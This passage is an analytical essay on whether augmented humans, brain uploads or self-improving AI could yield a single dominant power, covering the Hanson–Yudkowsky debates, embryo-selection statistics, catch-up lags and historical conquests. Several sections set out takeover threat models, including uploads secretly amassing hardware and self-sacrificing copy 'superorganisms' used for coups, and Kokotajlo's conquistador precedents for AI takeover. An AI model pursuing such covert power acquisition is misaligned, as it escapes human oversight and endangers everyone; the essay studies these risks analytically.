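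Yudkowsky was more worried about uploads arriving after nanotechnology. In his scenario, one team gets working uploads a day before its competitors and runs them on nanocomputers at 10,000 times human speed. Each hour of that lead gives the uploads more than a year of thinking time, which they use to make themselves faster. When a commenter asked how much production this would take, he answered that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and about a megawatt of electricity might be enough to outdo the world's biological researchers.

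Yudkowsky did not expect events to happen this way, because he thought someone would build a dangerous AI first. He argued more generally that races become less stable as groups bring more of production and research under their own control. The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If uploading arrived when computers could run a mind at only a hundredth of human speed, the first uploads would give their owners no special advantage. A small group with brain implants, thinking at ordinary speed, would have to keep improving its intelligence "fast and hard" to take over. He found such a takeover credible but suspected that Hanson would not.

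Hanson replied the next month in *Whither Manufacturing?*. He already doubted that a factory would make everything on site, and he now added a point about costs. Large plants process bulk materials more cheaply because a machine's throughput rises roughly with its volume, while the cost of building and running it rises roughly with its surface area. A machine twice as long, wide and high handles about eight times as much material for about four times the cost. Small plants save on transport and can offer more variety. Nobody knew how these advantages would balance out, and Hanson had already complained in 1996 that people speculating about nanotechnology did not acknowledge such uncertainties at the start.

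Hanson's other, more damaging objection is that manufacturers employ many expensive, intelligent people because they do not know how to automate those people's work, and often do not even know how they achieve the quality they do. He therefore doubted that fully automated manufacturing was possible without full AI. Much of his argument about location, by contrast, does not settle who would be dominant, because one country or company could own a network of large, specialised plants that together made all of each other's machines, and could double its output without outside help.

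The factories need not be microscopic either. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that ordinary robotic factories able to copy themselves would have much the same practical effect as molecular ones, and cites a claimed doubling time of about five weeks. Other estimates are slower:

- Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, expect AI-directed human workers to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would follow, and with current physical technology they could copy themselves about once a year.
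- AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what every industry buys from every other. It asks how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, and also finds that physical output would double roughly every year.

The difference between these estimates matters greatly in a race. A one-year lead gives the leader twice as many factories as its rival if factories double every year, but more than 1,300 times as many if they double every five weeks. In both of the slower estimates, AI takes over intellectual work first. Very clever people without a robot workforce could not expect the same growth, because they would still have to hire many others to build things.

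### Does improvement get harder?

The doubling times so far are assumptions. Whether a real group could keep doubling its abilities depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Billy Brown (1998), a contributor to the Extropians list, argued that technologies take more work to improve as they advance, and pointed to the rising human effort behind each new generation of computer processors. He thought designers of advanced nanotechnology might have to decide what to do with every atom, which he estimated at about 10^22 decisions per pound of material. A pound of carbon contains about 2 × 10^25 atoms, so his estimate was too low by a factor of about 2,000.

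Leitl (1998) disagreed in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, noting that living things are far more complex and robust than any machine, though no engineer designed them. He thought engineers could imitate evolution by letting computers generate and select designs. They could also build a computer from many identical cells, which would need only one good cell design. This makes Brown's count of atoms much less important, although someone would still have to test whether the selected designs worked.

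Vinge agreed with part of Brown's argument. In the 1998 discussion of his singularity idea, he said that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring about a singularity, because tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. He also imagined a future in which software's effectiveness rose only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of computing power added the same amount of effectiveness. He offered this as one way the singularity might fail to happen, without claiming it was true.

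Brown expected progress to come in jumps separated by plateaus. A group that kept improving one narrow ability would eventually have to wait for other abilities or technologies to catch up. In a follow-up message, he expressed the rate of progress as:

progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) ÷ (T × C)

Here R is the resources available to each researcher, P the number of researchers, I their average intelligence, T the current level of technology, and C the time and effort it takes them to communicate. T is in the denominator because advanced technologies are harder to improve.

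Hanson (1998) objected that the formula left out contributions from non-researchers, and he saw no acceleration in economic data from the previous half-century. Brown answered that he meant "researcher" broadly and was describing technological progress, which economic data may miss. Hanson also suggested a specific mathematical model, but Brown thought a detailed one impractical because most of the quantities are hard to measure.

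A crude model still helps. Suppose R, P and C stay fixed and progress means additions to T. The result then depends on how strongly better technology raises the researchers' intelligence.

| Researchers' intelligence | Growth of technology | Ratio of leader to a follower a fixed time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Slows down | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Rises in proportion to T | Adds the same amount each year | Shrinks towards 1 |
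| Rises with the square of T | Grows by the same percentage each year | Stays the same |
| Rises with the cube of T | Grows by a rising percentage each year | Keeps widening |

In this model, a leader's advantage can fade even if intelligence improves without end. Even a constant doubling time requires each doubling of technology to make researchers four times as intelligent. The requirement would be lower if technology also brought more researchers or resources, as Brown expected. No natural scale is known for T or I, so the powers in the table should not be taken as predictions.

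Hanson thought historical evidence supported the slower rows. People usually make the easiest improvements first, he wrote, so the next ones are harder. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating, and computers made engineers much more capable, but chips did not improve any faster as a result.

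Yudkowsky (1998) answered that none of these examples includes the crucial feedback, because better chips do not give chip designers better brains. When intelligence improves, the designer can see improvements that were not on the old list. This is a fair objection to Hanson's examples, but it does not show that there are many new improvements or that they are easy to make, since a cleverer designer may find many good ideas or may find out why the problem is hard.

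Yudkowsky developed this argument over the next fifteen years. In the 2008 exchange, he compared a bond whose owner spends the interest with one whose owner reinvests it. The first earns the same amount every year, while the second grows exponentially. He thought self-improvement was unlikely to proceed steadily and expected it either to stop quickly or to become explosive. He also noted that human ancestors' brains had grown about fivefold in roughly five million years, which suggested to him that the returns to larger brains had not fallen sharply on the way to human intelligence.

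In his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability you get by using what you already have to improve minds. He looked at evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer hardware, and proposed writing down explicit curves for these returns so that each side could say which ones the historical evidence ruled out. He did not settle the shape of the curve. The evolutionary evidence is also indirect, because natural selection produced human brains and did not become more intelligent as they grew.

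Brown concluded that the number of dominant powers also depended on how easy intelligence enhancement was. If it was so easy that a self-improving AI could become vastly superhuman by itself in a short time, there could be a single "Power", his word for such a mind. If it was harder, he wrote in March 1999, "there is never going to be a single Power", and many kinds of enhanced minds would improve themselves as a group. Later that year, he judged the harder case somewhat more likely and thought that enhanced humans would have a good chance of staying in charge in that case.

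Sandberg had already questioned the first half of this in an exchange that Brown quoted in January 1999. He expected self-improving AIs to appear at research institutions, companies and government projects around the world. He added that if improvement became extremely steep beyond some point, the second and third superintelligences might not be hard to make. Brown replied that hardware would be ready years before the software, so the first successful AI could become superintelligent within days and people would be too slow to interfere. Sandberg thought this assumed far too much, including that the AI could invent whatever it needed and get into someone's automated laboratory.

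Sandberg's point seems right to me as a correction to Brown. Ease of discovery alone does not favour a single winner, since rivals can easily discover the same treatment. The dangerous case is a hard first step followed by easy ones.

 The second half of Brown's claim is also too strong, because several enhanced groups could still fight or merge until one remained.

### How quickly do followers catch up?

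New technologies have often spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. If output doubles every 35 years, a country with a 45-year lead produces about 2.4 times as much as the follower. If output doubled every year, the same lead would mean producing about 35 trillion times as much.

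That average includes many poor countries that were not trying to overtake the leader, so it probably overstates the lag between serious rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. But if abilities doubled every year, even a four-year lag would mean a sixteenfold gap.

Artificial intelligence is a more recent example of rivals working hard to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. With a seven-month lead, the leader has twice its rival's ability if that ability doubles every seven months, and 128 times if it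 doubles every month.

These figures show that well-funded competitors can stay within months of a leader that keeps its best designs private, but the lag could be longer if AI did most of the research. The commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks and spying to fall sharply then, because no human employees would know the important secrets. Epoch's figures are also based on test scores, which a company can match while having far fewer computers and customers than its rival.

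Applying them to augmented people requires more caution. AI companies sell access to their models, so competitors can study what the models do, and a copy of a model can run on thousands of machines as soon as someone has the file. Uploads would be similar. A biological brain cannot be copied this way, so a rival that stole an enhancement method would still have to treat people and wait for the results, which could take decades if the treatment worked only on embryos. On the other hand, an augmented researcher who joins a rival takes her enhanced brain with her, whereas an engineer who leaves an AI company takes her knowledge but not the model.

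## How quickly could humans be augmented, and who would get it first?

The time rivals would need to catch up depends on how people are augmented. Five routes matter most: choosing among embryos, repeating that choice over several laboratory generations, editing genes, connecting brains to computers, and copying minds onto computers. Parents can already buy embryo selection, so its effects are the easiest to estimate.

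### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. This method doesn't alter the embryo's genes, so it can only select a favourable combination of variants the parents already carry.

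The gain depends mostly on how well the score predicts. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, put the best scores at up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, and King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* gives about 12% by early adulthood. Take 10% as a round figure. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and only half of the score's variance lies between children of the same parents. The predicted spread among siblings is therefore:

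15 × √(0.10 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.4 points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten embryos should therefore gain about 1.54 × 3.4, or 5 points, over one picked at random. Other predictors and smaller batches give these results:

| Variance in IQ the score explains | Spread among siblings | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
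| 4.3% | 2.2 points | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 10% | 3.4 points | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 19% | 4.6 points | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The bottom row matches the figures in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), that paper assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings and got a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The top row is close to the result in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), which paired the DNA of real adults at random and simulated their children. Its score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, and selection gained about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. The first paper sounds excited about selection and the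 second dismissive, but they hardly disagree about the mathematics. Shulman and Bostrom asked what a very good predictor could do, while Karavani and colleagues measured what the existing one did.

Better prediction helps more than extra embryos. In the model of Karavani and colleagues, a score that explained four times as much variance would double the gain, to about 6 points with ten embryos. Going from ten embryos to a thousand would multiply it by only about 1.7. (Their formula is an approximation, and exact values for a bell curve give 2.1.)

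Most couples would gain less than the table shows. The calculation assumes that the effects of variants simply add up and that partners are no more alike genetically than strangers. It also assumes that a couple has ten healthy embryos and that the top-scoring one leads to a birth, although a typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos and many fail to implant. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. In theory, using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 points, but he estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points in two groups of real patients.

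Another assumption is that a genetic score works as well between siblings as between strangers. Lin and colleagues found this assumption least safe for cognitive and educational traits. Parents with variants linked to long schooling may also own more books and live near better schools, so a comparison of strangers partly measures the effect of the home. Siblings grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them.

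Tests on siblings avoid this problem, and the newer ones are more favourable than the 2019 results. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint from the screening company Herasight, describes a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people. The researchers also tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. After correcting for the unreliability of short tests, they estimated that its association with underlying ability within families was about 0.45, which would mean it explains roughly 20% of the variance. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), a second company, Nucleus Genomics, claims 19% between siblings after a similar correction, and a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos, which matches what the formula gives for 19%.

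Both companies sell embryo screening, which is a reason to want independent tests. The correction is a standard way to estimate how a score relates to true ability when the test is noisy, but its result also depends on how noisy the test is. Still, a critic of the industry calculated an upper limit of 6 points with ten embryos in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a difference of only one point.

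The stronger criticism is that an average gain predicts little about a particular child. In one example from Karavani and colleagues, average parents choose the best of ten embryos with a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. Their child has an expected IQ of 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below the population average. Even these figures assume that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all of the inherited influence. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that in a study of 28 real families, the sibling with the highest score for height was the tallest in only 7, and the scores of that time predicted height far better than IQ.

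### The market in 2026

Companies are selling embryo screening despite these doubts. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, describes Herasight's screening for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks. Nucleus offers predictions about intelligence and tests for approximately 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection typically costs between $50,000 and $200,000, and that most customers are Silicon Valley executives, investors and entrepreneurs. It puts the number of children born this way at several hundred worldwide in 2025.

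Professional bodies oppose polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it "nascent and unproven" and said that clinics should not use it yet. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, also notes that it is not part of standard care. In September 2026, the American advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. Clinics can ignore these recommendations. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues that the field badly needs regulation, partly because the scores work poorly for people of non-European ancestry.

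The first people to get embryo selection are rich, but it will not turn their children into augmented humans in the sense used here. If a thousand average couples each used the 19% score to choose the best of ten embryos, about 4 or 5 of their children would have an IQ above 145, instead of the usual 1 or 2. Assuming the same bell curve, the United States already has more than 400,000 people with IQs that high, and they do not act together to run the country.

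Early customers don't get much of a head start either. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 will be about 25 in 2051, and other clinics can copy the method in the meantime. Herasight keeps its exact formula private, but its researchers reached the same conclusions with a benchmark score built from public data. Latecomers may even come out ahead, because a child's genes are fixed at conception while the scores keep improving. Parents with ten embryos could expect about 3 points from the 2019 score and, if the companies are right, 7 from the scores available in 2026. A software leader, by contrast, can install each improvement as it arrives.

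### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. They expected much more from iterated embryo selection, which combines it with sperm and eggs made from stem cells. Laboratory workers would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs in six months or less, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat, fitting many generations of breeding into a few years.

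At 5 points a round, ten rounds would take five years and add 50 points. That estimate is very generous because it assumes that useful variation would last through all ten rounds and that a score fitted to ordinary people would still work on embryos unlike anyone who has ever lived. Repeated crossing among relatives also causes inbreeding, so the breeders would need many donors or would have to use part of their selection to remove harmful recessive genes. But even a third of the gain would be more than twice the most that a single round offers customers today.

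Nobody can do iterated embryo selection with human cells yet. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn ordinary blood cells into human eggs. Success would also improve ordinary selection before anyone attempted ten rounds, because a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. With the 10% score, the best of a thousand would gain about 11 points. But every embryo would need testing, and Branwen expected the cost of testing to outweigh the extra gain once the number of embryos reached somewhere in the hundreds.

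In the 2010s, Branwen guessed that iterated selection was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Most of that is a fixed cost, so a programme that had paid it could produce many children for little more. Parents might not want these children, who would be more closely related to each other than to the people raising them, but a government that wanted an elite might not care. The government would have trouble keeping the crucial step, making eggs in the laboratory, to itself. Infertile couples would pay a great deal for such eggs, so companies are likely to develop them openly.

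### Editing genes

Editing changes the DNA of an embryo directly, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Embryo Editing* describes some practical advantages over selection. Doctors can edit a single embryo, so they do not need a large batch to choose from. If an edited embryo fails to implant, the next one can carry the same edits, whereas parents who use selection must fall back on an embryo with a lower score.

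Children with edited genomes were already alive when Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019, but raising intelligence this way would be far harder than changing a single gene. A polygenic score can use a variant that is only near the causal one, because the two are usually inherited together. Editing the nearby variant would have no effect, so an editor has to know which variant is causal, and nobody knows this for most variants linked to intelligence. Each correct edit would also add very little. If each added a quarter of an IQ point, a gain of 10 points would take 40 edits, and each edit could damage something else.

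A small team could probably hide this kind of work for a while. The Chinese scientist who produced the first edited babies kept his project from the public until after their birth in 2018. But he had to keep the secret for a few years at most, while a group that wanted to profit from its cleverer children would have to keep it for about twenty-five.

### Brain implants

An implant would work on adults, so there would be no wait for children to grow up. So far, implants have been used to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and, in trials, to let paralysed people control robot arms and communicate. In a trial published in 2021, a paralysed man wrote about 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting, which is slower than ordinary typing. All of these devices restore something that a person has lost, and making a healthy scientist cleverer would take much more progress.

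Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that implants were unlikely to produce minds far beyond the human range. The reading-group notes *SRG 4* summarise his reasons. Surgery carries serious health risks, and the eyes, ears and hands are already hard to beat as ways of getting information in and out. The brain's own processing is probably the tighter limit. A researcher who spends a tenth of her day looking things up would work only about 11% faster if an implant made every search instant. Bostrom also doubted that people could download skills or ideas from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

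Vinge was more open to a surprise. In the *Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he agreed that intelligence amplification, his broader term for raising human ability with technology, might be slow to develop, but wrote that it might be explosive once it happened. He added that it could "sneak up on us" out of research that did not seem relevant to the public. Medical implants would fit that description. If he was right, the slow phase would give many hospitals and companies time to learn the techniques, and a group that then found the decisive improvement would have competent rivals close behind. It could still pull away if each improvement made the next one easier, the feedback that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about.

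### Uploads

Nobody has yet scanned a human brain in enough detail to run it as an upload. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone would not be enough to run an upload.

Vinge thought the simplest uploads would be only weakly superhuman. They would think the same thoughts faster without becoming much greater "within themselves", but they would still look superhuman to outsiders. It takes decades to raise and train an engineer, while copying an uploaded one requires only another computer.

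Shulman built an argument for a sudden takeover on this difference. His guest post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, imagines a project whose uploads have just become cheaper than human engineers. He measured the project's knowledge, s, by the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the design. The rate at which knowledge grows depends on h, the amount of hardware, and e, the number of uploaded researchers that each unit of hardware can run:

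growth of s = h × e

Better knowledge raises e, since a more efficient design lets the same machines run more researchers. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and ten times as much hardware makes each doubling take a tenth as long. If e rises faster or more slowly, the percentage growth rate rises or falls, much as in the model based on Brown's formula. Shulman argued that a steady, comfortable pace would require a very particular relation between e and s, and a different one for every amount of hardware.

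The project's computing power could also jump if a government gave it a large share of the country's server farms, which Shulman thought would be enough to run many millions of copies at normal human speed. If 3,000 people had worked for ten years to reach that point, a million copies would put in the same 30,000 researcher-years of work in 11 days. They might make less progress, since experiments would still take time and, as Hanson expected, the easy savings would run out.

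Hanson's main objection was economic. A company that makes uploads cheaply earns profits, but anyone with money can invest in research. The company also doesn't get its own uploads at a discount. If it could rent one out for $200,000 a year but uses it in its own laboratory instead, it gives up $200,000, however little the electricity costs. Yudkowsky replied that whoever had the cheapest uploads would still get the cheapest research, and that this advantage would compound.

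Hanson is right once several companies offer uploads for rent, because rivals can then hire the same researchers at the same price. His argument is much weaker for the period before the first sale, when rivals cannot buy upload labour at any price. Shulman pointed out that the leader would have good reason to extend this period, since selling the technology would probably mean losing control of the design. The economist James Miller noted that a rival with good long-term prospects could raise as much money as it liked. But the rival would still need months to develop its own design, and a few months might be enough for the leader to become dominant.

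Shulman suggested two ways a private company could get so much hardware without being discovered. Its uploads could write books, music and games and sell them online without revealing who made them, or the company could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. He did not think the technology would stay in private hands for long. Once a government learned of it, he expected that government to take it over using national security law. The first holder of powerful uploads might therefore be a state, or the officials and engineers it put in charge, even if a company invented the technology.

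The leader in uploading would also be vulnerable to theft, as AI companies are, and the stolen uploads would already know how to improve the design. The thief's progress would then depend on hardware. An engineer who stole the uploads but had only a few servers would remain a minor problem, while a rival country with large data centres might catch up within days.

### Which lead could last?

Uploading is the most likely way for a small group to get a lead that nobody could close, because it is the only one of the five routes that could double ability several times within a few weeks. The group would need plenty of computers available as soon as uploading worked, and it would have to keep both the file and its existence secret until the group was too strong to stop. It would also need its copies to keep working together.

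Iterated selection is a more remote possibility, and its long delay could help the leader if the programme were secret. In an open market, twenty-five years would give others ample time to copy the method. But if a state hid its programme for twenty years, rivals who discovered it then could not produce adults of their own until twenty years after the state did, however much they spent. The state would have to hide the children as well as the laboratory. Its plan would also depend on no faster technology arriving before the children were old enough to be useful, and on several hundred very intelligent young people sharing the goals it had raised them to hold.

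## Could war, merger or agreement produce one power where markets do not?

A group with a large lead would still have to turn it into control over people who did not want to obey, and it could try to do so by force. A single power could also form if many minds acted as one political unit, or if the world's powers agreed to put an authority above themselves. Trade makes some of these outcomes more costly to pursue but does not rule any of them out.

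### From a lead to control

To conquer its rivals, the leader has to turn its knowledge into large numbers of weapons, disable the forces they could retaliate with, get the defeated population to obey, and keep anyone from rebuilding. Better research helps a great deal with making weapons but much less with getting people to obey.

The United States moved only part of the way toward becoming a single dominant power after 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, but it had only about nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948. Teams of specialists had to assemble each one by hand. American planners expected the Soviet army to answer an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40%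 of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

The monopoly brought little influence in peacetime either. In 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international agency controlled atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1948, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the few who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. The American government meanwhile cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

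The United States lacked the means for a quick victory, so nobody can tell what it would have done with them, although this history is often told as a case of restraint. A group with self-copying factories might have thousands of weapons, compared with the Americans' fifty, but it would have no allies and no army to occupy territory.

Leaders can also overrate their military technology. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) attributes this partly to ordinary errors of reasoning, such as noticing only the evidence that supports a plan. He also blames the American military's "can-do" culture, rivalry between its services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. Augmented people might make fewer reasoning errors, but they would still have careers and budgets to protect. An overconfident group could start a terrible war without gaining power from it.

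Rivals would respond. They can spy, rearm and form alliances, which political scientists call balancing. Soviet agents stole much of the design for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Yet most of Western Europe allied itself with the United States, then the only country with the bomb, because the Soviet army was closer and seemed more dangerous. An augmented group that looked harmless might likewise face no opposing alliance until late in its rise.

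A rival might also attack while it still can. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that the prospect of one AI project taking over could provoke other nuclear powers to strike first. Suppose a rival values its independence at 100 and expects a war to cost it 30. If it attacks today with a 70% chance of winning, the attack is worth 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40. If it waits two years, it will be too weak to fight and will stay independent only if the leader leaves it alone. Attacking is therefore better if the rival thinks the leader is more than 60% likely to take over. If the rival had a 40% chance of winning today, attacking would be better only if it thought a takeover was more than 90% likely.

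### Small forces and large empires

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three small European forces that defeated far larger opponents within a few years. He was writing about AI, but his cases fit a small group of unusually capable people rather well.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon.

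Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' technology was better, but not by enough to explain their conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for more than a century.

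The figures in his own account show how much Cortés depended on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army or less. They had joined and encouraged a revolt by cities that already resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took over the whole region.

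Critics also point to disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war. Europeans had no such advantage in Africa, where they often died of local diseases, and they did not conquer most of the interior until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the city, and that it struck his allies too. Even if disease removed 90% of an empire's strength, he argues, the rest was still vastly larger than the invading force. But an epidemic on that scale also disrupts whatever strength remains, because it kills commanders and officials and leaves the survivors fighting over who should replace them.

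Disease did not help Albuquerque, so Kokotajlo's reply relies heavily on him. But Albuquerque wanted ports, not whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the Red Sea trade route. His campaign shows that a small force could win many battles against rich opponents, but not that it could rule them.

These cases do weaken the assumption that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. A very persuasive group could get other people to supply most of the soldiers. Recruiting would probably be harder today, since potential allies can read about what happened to the cities that helped Cortés. None of the three men came close to founding a singleton. Each served a king who had several equals in Europe.

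### Expecting a war

A rival's decision to attack depends on what it expects the leader to do, and that expectation may be wrong. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson described how expecting a contest can create one. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race. A side that believes its opponent will accept nothing less than total victory stops sharing its discoveries, tolerates less dissent and puts everything into growth and fighting. The opponent sees this and concludes that it must do the same.

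Rivals can start moving toward war before anyone attacks. Hanson pointed out that the best strategy in a total war may be to grow quietly and convert wealth into weapons only at the end. Once people believe that, even an honest company's growth looks like preparation for war. He added that a large technological change makes the outcome of a conflict less predictable, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. Governments add to the danger by overestimating the advantage of moving first, and they have wasted a lot of money on races they thought they had to win.

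Yudkowsky replied that beliefs decide the outcome only for some technologies. He distinguished three kinds of "tech landscape":

| Landscape | If groups share their progress | If groups keep it private |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | Nobody dominates | One group pulls ahead and dominates |
| With cliffs, or hard to share | One group can still get the option of taking over | One group can get the option of taking over |

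He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the middle row and AI in the bottom one. Embryo selection looks smooth because its gains are small and slow. Uploading could fall in either of the other rows, depending on how suddenly the last step comes. Hanson's warning matters most in the middle row, where people who wrongly believed that sharing was hopeless would bring about the winner they feared.

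In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if the cliffs were real. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought this gave up too early, because people could make binding agreements before anyone reached the cliff and enforce them by continuous monitoring. If minds could not improve fast enough for a takeover, Yudkowsky would rather have uploads set up a common constitution, controlled by majority vote, than leave power divided.

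James Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the years just after the first uploads, and Yudkowsky a later time when minds improve themselves very fast. This explains some of their disagreement, but not Hanson's other complaint, that a team announcing a plan to build an AI that will take over the world is declaring war on everyone else. The announcement may start a serious conflict even if the plan could never have worked. The same would be true of a clinic whose patients talked about guiding humanity but were far too weak to do it.

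### Could copies act as one?

Any plan to seize power needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. If 1,000 people each independently have a 99.9% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them stay loyal is only 37%. Copies of one uploaded mind would not decide independently. If the original is loyal, all 1,000 copies will at first be loyal for the same reasons.

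Carl Shulman made this the centre of a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He used "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for a hive. An owner could test one upload thoroughly, save it, and run as many copies as a job required, then later delete the copies and start again from the saved version. Groups whose members accepted deletion would spend less on guards, supervisors and pay, and would tend to outcompete groups whose members insisted on their own survival. Superorganisms could also carry out a coup or enforce a treaty with far less fear of betrayal.

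Shulman had suggested the political use two years earlier, in a comment that Hanson quoted in *Total Tech Wars*. A state could fill its upload population with nationalists or ideologues who watched each other, then use them to disarm the world's dictatorships. He argued that this was also a problem for Hanson's hope that ordinary people would live on their investments after uploads took their jobs. That would require very obedient uploads, and anyone who could make uploads that obedient could use them to create a singleton.

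Copies would not remain identical, however. At 1,000 times human speed, two copies with different jobs would each have about thirty years of separate experience after eleven days. They might also quarrel even if they stayed identical. If the original wants to be in charge, every copy will too, but only one can be.

Frequent resets would limit this drift, but they would also erase what the copies had learned. A copy restarted every morning can still answer routine letters, but a researcher or general has to remember what happened last month. The copies with the most power would therefore be the hardest to reset. Because the copies are so alike, the same argument, bribe or software attack might also make every one of them change sides at once. The 1,000 independent conspirators are unlikely to change sides together, although one of them will probably talk.

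An essay in the magazine Palladium argues more broadly that minds and states hold together only while they face resistance from outside, and that a power which took over the world would face none. Its departments, cities and armed forces would need different things to do their work, and each would try to gain independence from the others. Their practical interests would conflict even if they agreed on ultimate values, so the essay concludes that taking over the world would be fatal to whoever managed it. As further evidence, it cites mathematicians' failure to design an artificial agent that provably keeps its goals while it changes itself.

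The Mongol empire fits this account, since it broke into rival parts within about half a century of Genghis Khan's death. But most factions in most countries compete for offices and budgets without founding new states, so internal politics alone does not show that a singleton would break up. Minds may also be reliable in practice even without a mathematical proof. Uploads would also have tools that the Mongols lacked. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload about to alter itself appoints a copy with the power to reverse the change.

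Bostrom also speculates that scanning technology might let advanced minds prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. If war broke out, competing alliances would bid for undecided members, and the winning side could never split afterwards. This would be a merger of different minds, not only of copies. Both ideas are untested, and both require someone to predict from a scan what a mind will do.

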